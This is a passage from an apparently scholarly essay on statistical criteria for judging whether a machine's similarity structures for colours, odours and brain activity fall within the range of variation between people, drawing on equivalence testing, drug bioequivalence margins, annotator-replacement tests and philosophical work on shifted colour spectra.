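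| Atypical people | Pairs that include one | Limit (95th percentile) | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.15 | 0.11 |

If 8 per cent of people in the sample are atypical, the largest 5 per cent of differences all come from pairs that include an atypical person, so those pairs set the limit. If only 2 per cent are atypical, such pairs make up less than 5 per cent of all pairs, and pairs of typical people set the limit. A machine that differs from people by 0.25 would pass in the first case and fail in the second, although no two people in either sample differ by 0.25.

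The switch happens when about 2.5 per cent of the sample is atypical. In a sample of 50 people, one atypical person appears in 4 per cent of the pairs and leaves the limit at 0.15. If two of the 50 were atypical, the limit would rise to about 0.34. Red-green colour blindness is much more common in men than in women, so a change in the proportion of men could cause this rise by accident.

The average difference is more stable, as the last column shows, but it is a poor outer limit because about four in ten pairs of people in the second sample differ by more than 0.11.

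A limit based on a mixed group can also be unfair to minorities. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) studied when a language model can replace one of the people who label data for researchers. In one simulation, these annotators were split into a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. Similarly, a machine with the same colour structure as a colour-blind person could fail a test against a mixed group, even though it matched some people perfectly.

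When the aim is to represent different perspectives, Omar and colleagues recommend testing the model against each group separately and requiring it to pass in all groups or in particular ones. For similarity structures, passing in one group should be enough, because no person matches every group either. Passing would then support a narrower claim, such as that a machine falls within the range of people with typical colour vision. This doesn't require deciding whether typical and colour-blind people share experiences, though it still assumes that people within each group do.

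### Near to whom

A limit on difference also needs a target. The rule could require a machine to be close to the average person, to at least one person, or to every person. The four-colour example from earlier gives a different result under each rule. To be fair to the machine, the table applies each rule to the people too. For the average-person rule, it compares both the machine and the person left out with the average of the other two people.

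| Rule | Machine | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of B and C | 0.83 | 0.91 | | |
| Average of A and C | 0.81 | | 0.88 | |
| Average of A and B | 0.90 | | | 0.75 |
| Nearest person | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Furthest person | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The machine is less typical than A and B but more typical than C, the most isolated person. Its closest match among the people is also closer than C's. It therefore passes if it only needs to resemble someone as well as C does, but fails if it must resemble everyone as well as every person does.

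A test that rewards closeness to the human average favours machines that are more typical than any real person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* for a related test of whether language models can replace annotators. The best possible model under their test always gives the annotators' average rating when answers are numbers and the majority's choice when they are categories, and it does at least as well as every annotator on every item. This is desirable when researchers want a single reliable label, but less obviously so when they are comparing experiences, because if people fall into clusters, the average may be a structure that nobody's experience has.

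Requiring a match with at least one person avoids this problem, but the requirement gets easier to meet as the sample grows. Adding people never makes the machine's nearest match worse, and almost any machine may resemble someone in a large enough sample, so a fixed limit would be too lenient in large samples. Comparing the machine's nearest match with people's own nearest matches, as in the table, partly corrects for this, because people's matches also get closer as the sample grows.

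Requiring a match with everyone, by contrast, is too strict. If the limit is the 95th percentile of differences between pairs of people, a new person from the same population would differ by more than that from 5% of people on average. The rule would therefore reject many ordinary people, and more of them as the sample grew.

The right target depends on the claim. One close match is enough to show that a machine shares somebody's experience of colour, but to show that it has the structure people have in common, one should compare it with an average. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) calculate both kinds of standard in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, using brain recordings from ten people who watched short videos. They compare each person with the average of the other nine and, separately, with single other people, so readers can see which standard a model has met.

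### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather and colleagues compare whole sets of distances, so they don't have to choose a single target. They call their proposal the NeuroAI Turing Test, after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. A complete model of a brain would have to pass on both behaviour and internal activity, but researchers can also apply the test to one brain area or one set of ratings.

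As described earlier, the test compares the distances between people with the distances between the model and each person, using whatever measure of distance suits the question. Ten people give 45 distances of the first kind and ten of the second. The model passes if two conditions hold:

1. a two-sample test, such as the rank-sum test, finds no difference between the two sets at the chosen significance level, so that p is at least 0.05, for example;
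2. the model's distances are not systematically larger, judging by a statistic such as the difference between the medians.

Taken literally, the first condition can also reject a machine for being too close to people. A machine with exactly the odour structure that people share would correlate at about 0.73 with each person, although people correlate with one another at only 0.53. With enough people, the test would detect this difference, and the machine would fail for being more typical than any of them. Feather and colleagues expect some models to surpass the similarity between brains by resembling an implicit average brain, and they do not describe this as a fault. If the question is only whether a machine is too far from people, the test should be one-sided.

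Both sets of distances need correcting for noise. For RSA, Feather and colleagues apply the correction introduced earlier, ρ = c/√(λ₁λ₂), to halves of each person's data:

corrected similarity = r(A₁, B₂) / √(r(A₁, A₂) × r(B₁, B₂))

Here r(A₁, B₂) is the correlation between the dissimilarity matrix from the first half of A's data and the one from the second half of B's. Feather and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that if X correlates strongly with Y, and Y with Z, then the correlation between X and Z is the product of the two. This holds for Gaussian noise but not always for other noise.

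They also say that researchers can apply the Spearman-Brown correction to the reliabilities in the denominator, which raises them to their full-data values. This overcorrects when the numerator comes from half of each person's data. Suppose the true correlation is 0.80 both between two people and between the machine and each person, and that each person's halves correlate at 0.50. The measured correlation between the two people's halves would be 0.40. Dividing by 0.50 recovers the true 0.80, but dividing by the raised reliability of 0.67 gives 0.60. For a noiseless machine, where only the person's data need correcting, the result would be 0.69. The machine would therefore look closer to people than they are to one another, although the true correlations are equal.

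Feather and colleagues discuss two objections, that the test is too lenient and that it is impossibly strict. They reply to the first that bad models pass because the data are poor. Researchers can check for this by measuring how the similarity between subjects changes as they record more neurons, show more stimuli or add repetitions. They need more data if the similarity keeps rising, but if it levels off, the remaining dissimilarity reflects real differences between individuals. A model that passes should also face further rounds with new stimuli and measures, much as Turing's judge would keep asking questions.

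This advice is sensible, but the model still passes when the data are poor. Following the advice could also make a limit based on human variation very strict. In the mouse visual cortex, one extrapolation that Feather and colleagues cite suggests that the similarity between animals would approach 1 as more neurons were recorded. If people turned out to be that similar, the human range would shrink almost to nothing and a machine would have to match them almost exactly.

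They reply to the charge that the test is impossibly strict by pointing out that models have already come close to passing for some brain areas, and that better models and experiments are needed for the areas where models fall short. This is a good reason to think the test is achievable, but it doesn't show that the standard is the right one. They also suggest a stricter version for models meant to explain individual differences, in which copies of a model trained from different random starting points should vary as much as animals do. This would be relevant to claims about a type of machine, but a single machine doesn't need to vary, just as a single person doesn't.

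### Failing to find a difference

A more basic weakness of the test's first condition is that noisy data make it easier to meet. The noise ceiling has the same weakness. An equivalence test avoids this by reversing the burden of proof. The researcher first states the largest acceptable gap, called the margin, and the machine passes only if the data rule out anything larger. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap larger than the margin in each direction. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90 per cent confidence interval to lie within the margin.

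Suppose the machine is, on average, 0.03 further from people than people are from one another, and the margin is 0.05. Whether the machine passes depends on the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimated gap.

| Standard error | Gap divided by standard error | Difference test | 90% interval for the gap | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.75 | Pass | −0.04 to 0.10 | Fail |
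| 0.01 | 3 | Fail | 0.01 to 0.05 | Pass |

In the noisy experiment, the difference test passes the machine because a gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The equivalence test fails it because the true gap could be as large as 0.10. In the precise experiment, the difference test detects the gap and fails the machine, but the equivalence test passes it because the upper end of the interval, 0.046, is within the margin. Someone who wants a machine to pass therefore has a reason to collect less data under the difference test and more under the equivalence test.

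The standard error is easy to underestimate because the pairs are not independent. Ten people give 45 pairs, but each person is in nine of them, so one person with an unusual structure shifts all nine distances together. The 45 pairs therefore amount to only about ten independent observations. For this reason, Höfling and colleagues, who use 50 pairings of their ten participants, divide by 10 instead of 50 when they estimate the uncertainty. If the standard error of 0.01 in the table came from treating 45 pairs as independent, a more realistic value would be about 0.02, and both verdicts would change back to those for the noisy experiment.

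Ordinary two-sample tests make the same mistake, because they treat each distance as an independent observation. A better method is to resample people with replacement many times, recalculating both sets of distances each time and leaving out pairs that match a person with themselves. The spread of the results then reflects the number of people instead of the number of pairs.

An equivalence test would still fail a machine for being much closer to people than they are to one another. Omar and colleagues therefore prefer a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the model is not worse by more than the margin. They keep the equivalence test for studies of disagreement between people, because a model that makes annotators look more unanimous would hide that disagreement. The non-inferiority test suits the human range better, since nobody would deny that a machine shares people's experience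 just because its structure is too typical.

Both versions of the test need a margin, even for someone who wants machines to be no further from people than people are from one another. With a margin of zero, no machine could pass the equivalence test, and a machine could pass the non-inferiority test only if it were demonstrably closer to people than they are to one another. The 0.05 in the example was arbitrary, so it helps to look at fields that have had to justify such a number.

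### How drug regulators set a margin

A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, but the body may absorb it differently. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) describes several ways to decide whether the two drugs are close enough. The standard method compares averages. For a measure such as peak concentration in the blood, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages should usually lie between 80 and 125 per cent.

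The guidance also describes individual bioequivalence, which uses ordinary variation as a yardstick. A patient who takes the original drug twice will not absorb exactly the same amount each time. The copy is acceptable if switching to it changes a patient's result by not much more than taking the original again would. The criterion, applied to the logarithm of the measure, is:

((μT − μR)² + σD² + σWT² − σWR²) / σWR² ≤ θI

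T is the test product (the copy) and R is the reference product (the original). The first term is the squared difference between their averages. σD² measures how much the difference between the products varies from patient to patient. σWT² is the variance in one patient's results when the patient takes T repeatedly, and σWR² is the same variance for R. θI is the allowed multiple.

The formula follows from comparing two expected squared differences. If the same person takes T once and R once, the expected squared difference is (μT − μR)² + σD² + σWT² + σWR². If they take R twice, it is 2σWR². Subtracting the second from the first gives the numerator, and dividing by σWR² expresses the excess in units of ordinary variation.

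For example, suppose the averages differ by 0.10, σD² is 0.01, σWT² is 0.05 and σWR² is 0.04. The numerator is 0.10² + 0.01 + (0.05 − 0.04), or 0.03, and dividing it by σWR² gives a criterion of 0.75. If both products varied more from one occasion to the next, with σWT² at 0.17 and σWR² at 0.16, the numerator would still be 0.03 but the criterion would fall to 0.19, so the rule allows more difference when the original product is more variable.

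The guidance limits this effect at both ends. For products that vary very little, scaling by variation would make the test needlessly strict, so the guidance replaces σWR² in the denominator with a fixed value. It also requires the estimated ratio of the averages to stay between 80 and 125 per cent, however variable the original is. A limit based on human differences could use the same safeguards by setting a minimum tolerance for items on which people hardly differ and a fixed maximum for items on which they differ greatly.

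The yardstick is narrower than the human range because it covers only how much one person varies from one occasion to the next. The equivalent for experience would be how much A's colour structure changes between two months, after removing measurement noise. This has a philosophical advantage, since it is easier to believe that red looks the same to A in both months than that it looks the same to A and B. The limit would probably also be much stricter, because one person's structure should vary less over time than structures differ between people. The 2001 guidance also includes population bioequivalence, which is closer to the human range because it uses the total variation, including differences between people.

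In each case, the allowed amount comes from outside the data on variation. The guidance says that the 80 to 125 per cent limit generally rests on clinical judgement about which products should not reach the market, and that θI depends on establishing standards. *Individual bioequivalence revisited* (2001) states that the individual approach was meant to ensure that a patient could switch products without a change in efficacy or safety. If patients became ill after switching to drugs that met the criterion, regulators would know the limit was too wide.

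FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft revision of the guidance, notes that the individual method "is not currently used in the regulatory setting".

### How annotator tests set a margin

Calderon and colleagues also measure a language model against ordinary differences between people. Their test requires at least three annotators and, they find, often only 50 to 100 labelled items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and, for each item, compares how well the model and that annotator agree with the others. Whichever agrees better scores a success, and both do if they tie. The model beats an annotator if its success rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance, ε. It passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple comparisons.

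Suppose an annotator does better than the model on 20 of 100 items, the model does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the annotator's rate is 0.85 and the model's is 0.80. If the allowance ε is 0.1, the gap of 0.05 is smaller than ε, but not by a statistically significant amount, so the model doesn't beat this annotator. If ε is 0.2, the gap is smaller by a significant amount, so the model does beat the annotator.

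Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Part of their reason is that replacing an expert saves more time and money, so researchers can accept a greater loss of quality. They also examined how the results changed with ε. Below 0.05, every model they tested failed on nearly every dataset, and above 0.3, nearly all of them passed, so they looked for useful values in between. That is reasonable for a test meant to distinguish between models, but it means the performance of existing models helped set the standard they have to meet. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that any value can be valid if the user justifies it.

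Omar and colleagues, who include all three people who created the earlier test, set the margin differently. They draw three human answers for each item, replace one with the model's answer, and check how much agreement among the three falls. They allow a fall of up to 10 per cent of the disagreement among people. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04.

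They chose 10 per cent by simulation. Because they had created the correct answers, they knew which simulated models were more accurate than the simulated people. At 10 per cent with 200 items, the test passed 98 per cent of the better models and fewer than 5 per cent of the worse ones. The simulation is a stronger justification than cost, but it requires a correct answer for each item.

Calderon and colleagues advise using a smaller margin in their test when annotators are unreliable, whereas the margin in Omar and colleagues' test grows as people disagree more. A growing margin can let a model that answers at random pass when human agreement is low. In a panel of three, the model's answers affect two of the three pairs, so agreement falls to about a third of its previous value. If human agreement is 0.60, it drops to 0.20, far more than the margin of 0.04 allows. If human agreement is only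 0.05, it drops to about 0.02, which is well within the margin of 0.095. In the simulations, random models began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. Any limit that widens with human differences needs a similar minimum level of human agreement, especially for smell, where people differ a great deal.

None of these justifications applies to experience. A margin that is too wide harms no patient, replacing a person saves no money, and there is no list of correct experiences to calibrate the test against. Simulation can still show how often a given rule would pass machines whose structures differ from people's by more than the margin allows, but not how large a difference in structure would have to be to change what red looks like.

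### Choosing the measure

All these limits depend on how one measures distance in the first place. Thobani and colleagues let variation between subjects settle that too, since they allow only the transformations needed to translate one subject's responses into another's. To judge a candidate set of transformations, they check whether it matches the same brain area across animals and also keeps different areas apart. If a is the average distance from one animal's area to the same area in other animals, and b is the average distance to other areas, the score is:

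(b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6. A measure that is too flexible lowers b by making everything look alike, while one that is too strict raises a by making even the same area look different in two animals.

Thobani and colleagues first tried this on simulated subjects, copies of an image-recognition network trained from different random starting points. Linear regression, a common choice, translated the responses of the middle layers only moderately well because each layer applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to its signals. Before this step, the copies were almost linear transformations of one another. The researchers therefore undid the curve, applied a linear transformation and reapplied the curve. This translated responses between copies more accurately and also distinguished the layers better. A seven-layer network, a much more flexible method,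 translated about as accurately as the new method but distinguished the layers less well. Pairing individual units, a stricter method, was worse at both. RSA also distinguished the layers less well than the new method.

Researchers could similarly choose between correlation, rank correlation and unsupervised alignment by asking which one matches people with one another while separating structures that differ. But Thobani and colleagues knew in advance which layers or brain areas should match. Nobody has such a list for colour experience, and deciding whether a typical person and a colour-blind person should match would bring back the circularity in choosing the reference population. That decision would also affect which transformations count as harmless. If the population included colour-blind people, mapping its members accurately onto one another would require allowing transformations that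 move reds and greens closer together. A machine that confused red with green could then pass by the same transformation.

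## How machines compare with the human range

A machine can be as close to people as they are to one another even though much of its similarity structure is unlike any person's. We can see how by splitting its structure into parts, as we did for people.

### What a passing machine may look like

Part of a machine's structure follows the shared structure, as part of a person's does. The rest is foreign structure. If the machine's structure correlates with the shared structure at r, foreign structure makes up 1 − r² of the variance in the machine's structure.

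As long as the foreign structure is unrelated to people's own deviations, the machine correlates with a person at r√ρ. The pass condition, already used for smell and hue, is then:

r ≥ √ρ

The table applies this to the earlier hue and smell estimates and to the careless and diverse groups, which both had an uncorrected correlation of 0.40.

| People | Correlation between two people | Lowest passing r | Largest foreign share |
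|---|---|---|---|
| Hues around the whole circle | 0.87 | 0.93 | 13% |
| Careless group, corrected | 0.80 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 28 odours | 0.53 | 0.73 | 47% |
| Diverse group, corrected | 0.50 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Either group, uncorrected | 0.40 | 0.63 | 60% |

The last row gives the results of comparing a noise-free machine with uncorrected correlations between people. For the careless group, the largest foreign share rises from 20 to 60 per cent, only because those people rate erratically.

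In the corrected rows, the largest foreign share is 1 − ρ, which is also the share of a typical person's structure that is peculiar to that person. The condition is therefore fair about the size of the machine's difference, but it does not account for the kind of difference. People's deviations from the shared structure cancel out across the population, so the machine's foreign structure has an average correlation of about zero with them, even if it closely resembles one person's deviation. As a result, a rule based on the average correlation cannot distinguish a machine that deviates as some people do from one that deviates as nobody does.

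Suppose that half of a population deviates from the shared structure in one way and the other half in the opposite way, and that ρ is 0.80. Two people from the same half have identical structures and correlate at 1, while two people from different halves correlate at 0.60. A machine with an r of 0.89, whose foreign structure is unrelated to this division, correlates at 0.80 with everybody. The machine passes because this equals the average correlation between people, even though it has no exact counterpart in the population and every person does.

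Whether the NeuroAI Turing Test would reject this machine depends on the statistical test used, and Feather and colleagues allow several. If distance is 1 minus the correlation, the distances between people are 0 or 0.40, and the machine's are all 0.20. A rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of distances tends to be larger than the other, would show no difference here. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distributions and would reject the machine if enough people took part.

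### Checking the direction of a difference

A better check compares how the machine deviates with how people vary. Researchers would subtract the shared structure from each person's matrix and find the patterns that account for most of the remaining variation, for example with principal component analysis. They would then measure how far the machine deviates along each pattern, relative to the spread among people.

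In this example, people vary a lot along one pattern, less along another and hardly at all along a third.

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Overall size | Sum of squared ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among people | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | | |
| A person's deviation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 3 |
| The machine's deviation | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 101 |

The machine deviates less than the person overall, but its deviation along the third pattern is ten times the standard deviation among people. The last column gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the sum of the squared deviations after each is divided by the standard deviation in the top row. If people's deviations follow a normal distribution, 95 per cent of people score below 7.8. The machine scores 101, so it is far outside the human range.

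A small sample reveals few of the ways in which people can vary. The deviations of ten people from their own average span at most nine patterns, while a matrix of 58 colours has 1,653 entries. An eleventh person would also deviate in ways that the first ten did not. Researchers should therefore leave out each person in turn, score that person as if they were a machine, and check whether the machine scores worse than the people left out. They also need repeated measurements, because noise makes people seem to vary along every possible pattern.

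A version of this check is already possible for hue. In the hue-scaling study by Emery and colleagues, nine narrow factors accounted for 76 per cent of the variance between people across 36 hues. If a machine's deviations were random across the 36 hues, the nine factors would account for only about 25 per cent (9/36) of their variance. Such a machine would differ from people in kind, even if its deviations were no larger than theirs. The comparison should use people whose data did not help define the factors, for whom the figure would be somewhat below 76 per cent.

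The choice of test items can also reveal ways in which a network differs from people. Guo and colleagues found a wider gap between networks and people on pairs of faces chosen to make the networks disagree. They repeated the experiment with two other kinds of face. A network trained to identify people in photographs predicted people's judgements of randomly chosen photorealistic faces better than the five other models did. On randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from various angles, it did significantly worse than four of them.

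To compare a machine with the human range, researchers could adapt Guo and colleagues' way of choosing pairs and look for those on which the machine disagrees most with the average person. If some people share the machine's peculiarity, their judgements of these pairs will agree with the machine's. But choosing pairs this way makes any machine seem unusual, and would do the same to a person. Researchers would therefore have to choose pairs in the same way for each person left out of the average, and compare the machine's result with theirs.

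### Closer to people than people are

Foreign structure can go unnoticed partly because a machine has an advantage that offsets it. As the odour example showed, a machine with exactly the structure people share comes closer to them than they are to one another. Its correlation with a person is √ρ, which is higher than the correlation between two people, ρ, unless people agree perfectly or not at all. The advantage is largest when ρ is 0.25 and √ρ is 0.50.

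Feather and colleagues compare this to the wisdom of the crowd, in which the average of many people's estimates is more accurate than most individual estimates. They cite studies in which language models' ratings matched people's ratings more closely than other individuals' ratings did. They expect the effect mainly in higher-level tasks, where people differ more, and in models trained on diverse data. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a small advantage when ρ is high.

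Even a very simple system can benefit. Snitz and colleagues' odour formula uses only 21 chemical features, yet its predictions correlated at 0.85 with average ratings. If ρ were 0.53 for those pairs, as in the fingerprint study, the formula's correlation with a typical person, corrected for noise, would be about 0.85 × 0.73, or 0.62. It would then be closer to people than they are to one another, so it would pass. The comparison is rough because the fingerprint study used different odours and a different method. The result also depends on the pairs. On mixtures with no ingredients in common, the formula's correlation with average ratings was 0.52. The same calculation gives a correlation of only 0.38 with a typical person, so the formula would fail.

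A machine may correlate with people better than they correlate with each other and still contain a lot of foreign structure. With 28 odours, the correlation between people (ρ) is 0.53. A machine whose correlation with the shared structure (r) was 0.80 would correlate with people at 0.58, even though 36 per cent of its variance was foreign. Researchers should also report r, which is the machine's correlation with people divided by √ρ (here 0.58/0.73, or 0.80), because a machine has all of the shared structure and nothing else only if r is 1.

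Noise can create the same impression as the average-person effect. The earlier model scored 0.50 with people who correlated at 0.40 with one another. Its r is 0.50/0.63, or 0.79, in both the careless and the diverse group. The table shows what would happen if everyone rated each pair enough times to eliminate the noise.

| | Between people | Between machine and people |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups, one set of ratings | 0.40 | 0.50 |
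| Careless group, unlimited ratings | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Diverse group, unlimited ratings | 0.50 | 0.56 |

In the careless group, the machine is ahead only because of noise and falls behind once the noise is removed. It stays ahead in the diverse group because people there really differ, and the machine is closer to what they share.

### Machines and brains

Most studies that compare machines with the level between subjects use brain recordings. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90 per cent of that level in macaques, in mouse visual cortex and in scans of people viewing natural images. Models also come close in the rodent medial entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. They fall far short in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates. In scans of people listening to sounds, models are clearly below the level between people when researchers compare dissimilarity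 matrices.

These percentages depend partly on how researchers compute the level between animals. Recordings often contain too few neurons from each animal to predict another animal's responses well. In that case, Feather and colleagues recommend predicting one animal's responses from the pooled neurons of all the others. This should set a higher standard than a single animal would, so 90 per cent of a pooled level is a better result than 90 per cent of a level computed between pairs of animals.

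Höfling and colleagues compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of the ten people described earlier, who had watched about 1,100 three-second videos. For each of 19 visual regions, they chose each model's best layer on one set of videos and tested it on another. They scored the models with linear prediction and RSA, and divided each score by the average score between two people.

With linear prediction, the best models matched or exceeded the level of similarity between people in most brain regions. The best score in each region ranged from 0.79 times that level in FST to 1.33 times in LO1. With RSA, no model reached the level between people in any region. A version of the video model V-JEPA 2 had the highest score, about 0.86 times that level in V6, but it reached only 0.57 in V1.

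The gap between the measures makes sense, because linear prediction does not penalise a model for representing features that the brain region doesn't. Suppose a brain region responds only to the speed of things in a video, while a model represents speed and colour equally strongly. Linear prediction learns a weight for each of the model's features, so it would give colour a weight of zero and predict the region perfectly. RSA uses the model's dissimilarities without reweighting the features. If the model's dissimilarity between two videos is the sum of the squared differences in speed and colour, and the two features are unrelated, its dissimilarity matrix would correlate with the region's at only 0.71. RSA is the more relevant measure for shared experience, because the proposal concerns the machine's whole similarity structure rather than the part that someone could extract from it.

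Even the RSA scores make the models look closer to people than they are, because Höfling and colleagues divide by correlations that still include noise. In V6, the V-JEPA 2 model correlated with people at about 0.20. That was 0.86 of the correlation between people, so two people must have correlated at about 0.23. Each person's correlation with the shared structure would then be √0.23, or 0.48, which gives the model an r of 0.20/0.48, or about 0.42. The square of that is about 0.18, so a model at 86 per cent of the level between people may have more than 80 per cent foreign structure. This estimate assumes that all pairs of people are about equally similar, but a moderate departure from that would not change the conclusion.

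Höfling and colleagues' other standard compares each person with the average of the nine others, and noise affects it less. They say this standard is substantially higher and may be a more meaningful target. If averaging the recordings works much like averaging matrices, the lower-bound formula puts it at about 0.41 for V6, and the model would reach only half of that. They add that low scores are hard to interpret in any case, because there are many more ways to match a brain poorly than to match it well.

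They therefore propose a further test of how a region relates to other regions. For example, the test takes one person's activity in V1 and scores how well it matches another person's activity in each of the 19 regions. This list of scores is V1's alignment pattern, and a model of V1 should produce a similar list. In this invented example with four regions, both models match V1 equally well.

| | V1 | V2 | V4 | MT | Correlation with people's pattern |
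|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Model X | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Model Y | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.52 |

Model X matches the other regions less and less well, just as a person's V1 does. Model Y matches MT, a motion area, better than it matches V1, so its V1 score probably reflects something general about the videos rather than anything specific to V1.

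In the real data, the RSA-based patterns were stable across people. The correlation between one person's pattern and the average pattern of the others ranged from 0.68 to 0.91 across regions. The patterns also resembled a map of the physical connections between regions, made from scans of 1,065 other people, although this similarity was above chance in only six regions. No model's patterns resembled people's patterns as closely as people's patterns resembled each other. The V-JEPA models, which had the best overall scores, did poorly on this test in most regions.

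People's patterns can be stable even where their dissimilarity matrices are noisy. In V6, patterns correlated at 0.83, compared with about 0.23 for the matrices of two people. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first involves an average over many people, but they suggest that a test based on relations between regions can reject models that a test of one region would accept. A similar test may be possible with judgements, where a machine's colour structure should match people's colour structure better than, for example, their structure for colour names.

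Choosing the best-matching layer can inflate a model's score. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) compared brain scans of eight people looking at photographs with several language and vision models. Their RSA results show the best-matching layer for each participant. If a model had twelve equally good layers, and each measured correlation had an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the twelve would exceed the true value by about 0.03 on average. That matters when correlations between people are as low as 0.23. The best-matching layer may also differ from person to person, so a good average doesn't necessarily mean that any single layer matches everyone well. Höfling and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing one layer for all participants and testing it on new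 videos.

### Machines and human judgements

Studies of judgements come closer to the colours, tones and smells of the original proposal, but they rarely report how well two people agree after correction for noise. For example, Kawakita and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4's colour ratings and the average ratings of 426 people, which does not directly measure how far GPT-4 is from individuals.

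A rough estimate is still possible. In the later study by the same team, averages of two groups of 128 people correlated at 0.88. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of about 0.96 for an average of 426 people, which puts GPT-4's corrected correlation with the shared structure at 0.77/0.98, or 0.79. The pass mark for hues around the whole circle was 0.93, so GPT-4 would fail, with about 38 per cent foreign structure. It would pass only if the group average's reliability were below about 0.68, which is unlikely with so many people. The pass mark is the weakest step, because it comes from hues of equal brightness and nobody has measured ρ for the 93 colours in the study. If ρ for those colours were 0.62 or lower, GPT-4 would pass.

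Unsupervised alignment seems to give the opposite result, with GPT-4 much closer to people than one group of people is to another. It matched 91.4 per cent of GPT-4's colours to the same colours in the group of 426, but only 51 per cent between two groups of 128 people. These percentages cannot show whether GPT-4 is within the human range, because they differ in more than who is being compared. The group of 426 is larger, so its average contains less noise, and the two studies prepared the ratings differently before aligning them. A fair test, which no one has yet run, would align GPT-4 with each group of 128 in exactly the way the groups were aligned with each other.

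A machine can also come close to people's judgements of pictures through captions. Bavaresco and colleagues had vision-language models write captions for photographs, then fed the captions to language models trained only on text. The similarity structure of the captions was closer than that of vision-only models to people's judgements of how similar the images were. Language models designed to compare the meanings of texts did better than those designed to predict the next word.

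The only visual information these language models received was in the captions. Their success suggests that people judge photographs largely by what is in them, which a caption can record. A caption such as "a train in the countryside" gives little information about the exact green of the hills, so the result may not extend to fine shades of colour. A high correlation on photographs of scenes or objects is therefore weak evidence about a machine's similarity structure for simple sensory qualities.

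Ogg and Wolmetz (2024), in *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, compared machines with the agreement between individuals. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4 that accepts images to rate the similarity of pairs from a set of 67 objects, such as an apple and a hand. To simulate different participants, they gave the model a different name each time, such as Ms Garcia or Dr Kim, and used a setting that makes its answers more varied. The models are now old, and the items were objects rather than sensory qualities, but few studies have looked at the spread between individuals in this way.

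The rank correlation with people's average ratings was 0.70 for GPT-4's average ratings and 0.46 for GPT-3.5's. Whether 0.70 is enough depends on how well individuals agree. If two people correlated at 0.50, for example, each would correlate at 0.71 with the shared structure. GPT-4's average would then correlate with a typical person at about 0.70 × 0.71, or 0.50, the same as another person would. This comparison is lenient because it uses an average of many machine ratings but noisy ratings from individual people. If each person's ratings had a reliability of 0.70, the correlation between two people after correcting for noise, ρ, would be 0.71. The threshold would then rise to 0.85, which GPT-4 would not reach.

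No model reproduced both the typical level of agreement between people and its range. GPT-4 was closer to the human average than GPT-3.5, but its simulated participants were too similar to one another. If researchers used them in place of people to estimate the human range, the estimate would be too narrow and the pass mark too strict. The lack of variation does not count against GPT-4 as a single candidate.

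Making the model's answers more random would not solve this problem. It would lower the agreement between simulated participants only by adding noise, whereas people differ in ways that persist when they repeat the task. Researchers could check for lasting differences by running each simulated participant twice. If Ms Garcia's two sets of ratings correlate no better with each other than with Dr Kim's, then using different names has not produced individual structures, and the variation between simulated participants is only noise from a single model.

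## Whether staying within the human range means sharing the experience

A machine that stayed within the human range would be about as close to people as they are to one another. That is a fact about similarity structures. To conclude that the machine shares the character of human experience, provided it has experiences at all, one needs an argument with three premises:

1. An experience's place in a similarity structure fixes its character.
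2. People within the human range share the character of their experiences, even though their structures differ.
3. A structural difference that leaves this sharing intact between two people also leaves it intact between a person and a machine.

The first premise is structuralism. The second turns a measurement of human differences into a tolerance, and the third extends the tolerance to machines.

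### Shifted spectra

Philosophers have long imagined people with inverted colours, to whom tomatoes look the way grass looks to everyone else. In *Jack and Jill have shifted spectra*, Block (1999) makes the more modest claim, supported by evidence, that colours probably look slightly different to people of different gender, race or age. He argues that these shifts support some of the same philosophical conclusions as inversion.

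Block's evidence comes from differences between people's eyes. Cones, the cells that detect colour, differ from person to person in which wavelengths they respond to most strongly. The pigment that filters light before it reaches the cones varies with age and skin colour. When people mix red and green light to match an orange, women tend to find men's matches too red or too green. Block emphasises gender, race and age because nobody can reasonably say that one of these groups sees colours normally and the others are defective.

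The brain might compensate for some differences between eyes, but compensation is less able to explain the matching results. Suppose a mixture and an orange light look identical to Jack but different to Jill. If each light looked the same to Jill as it does to Jack, the two lights would look identical to her too. So at least one of the lights must look different to Jill than it does to Jack.

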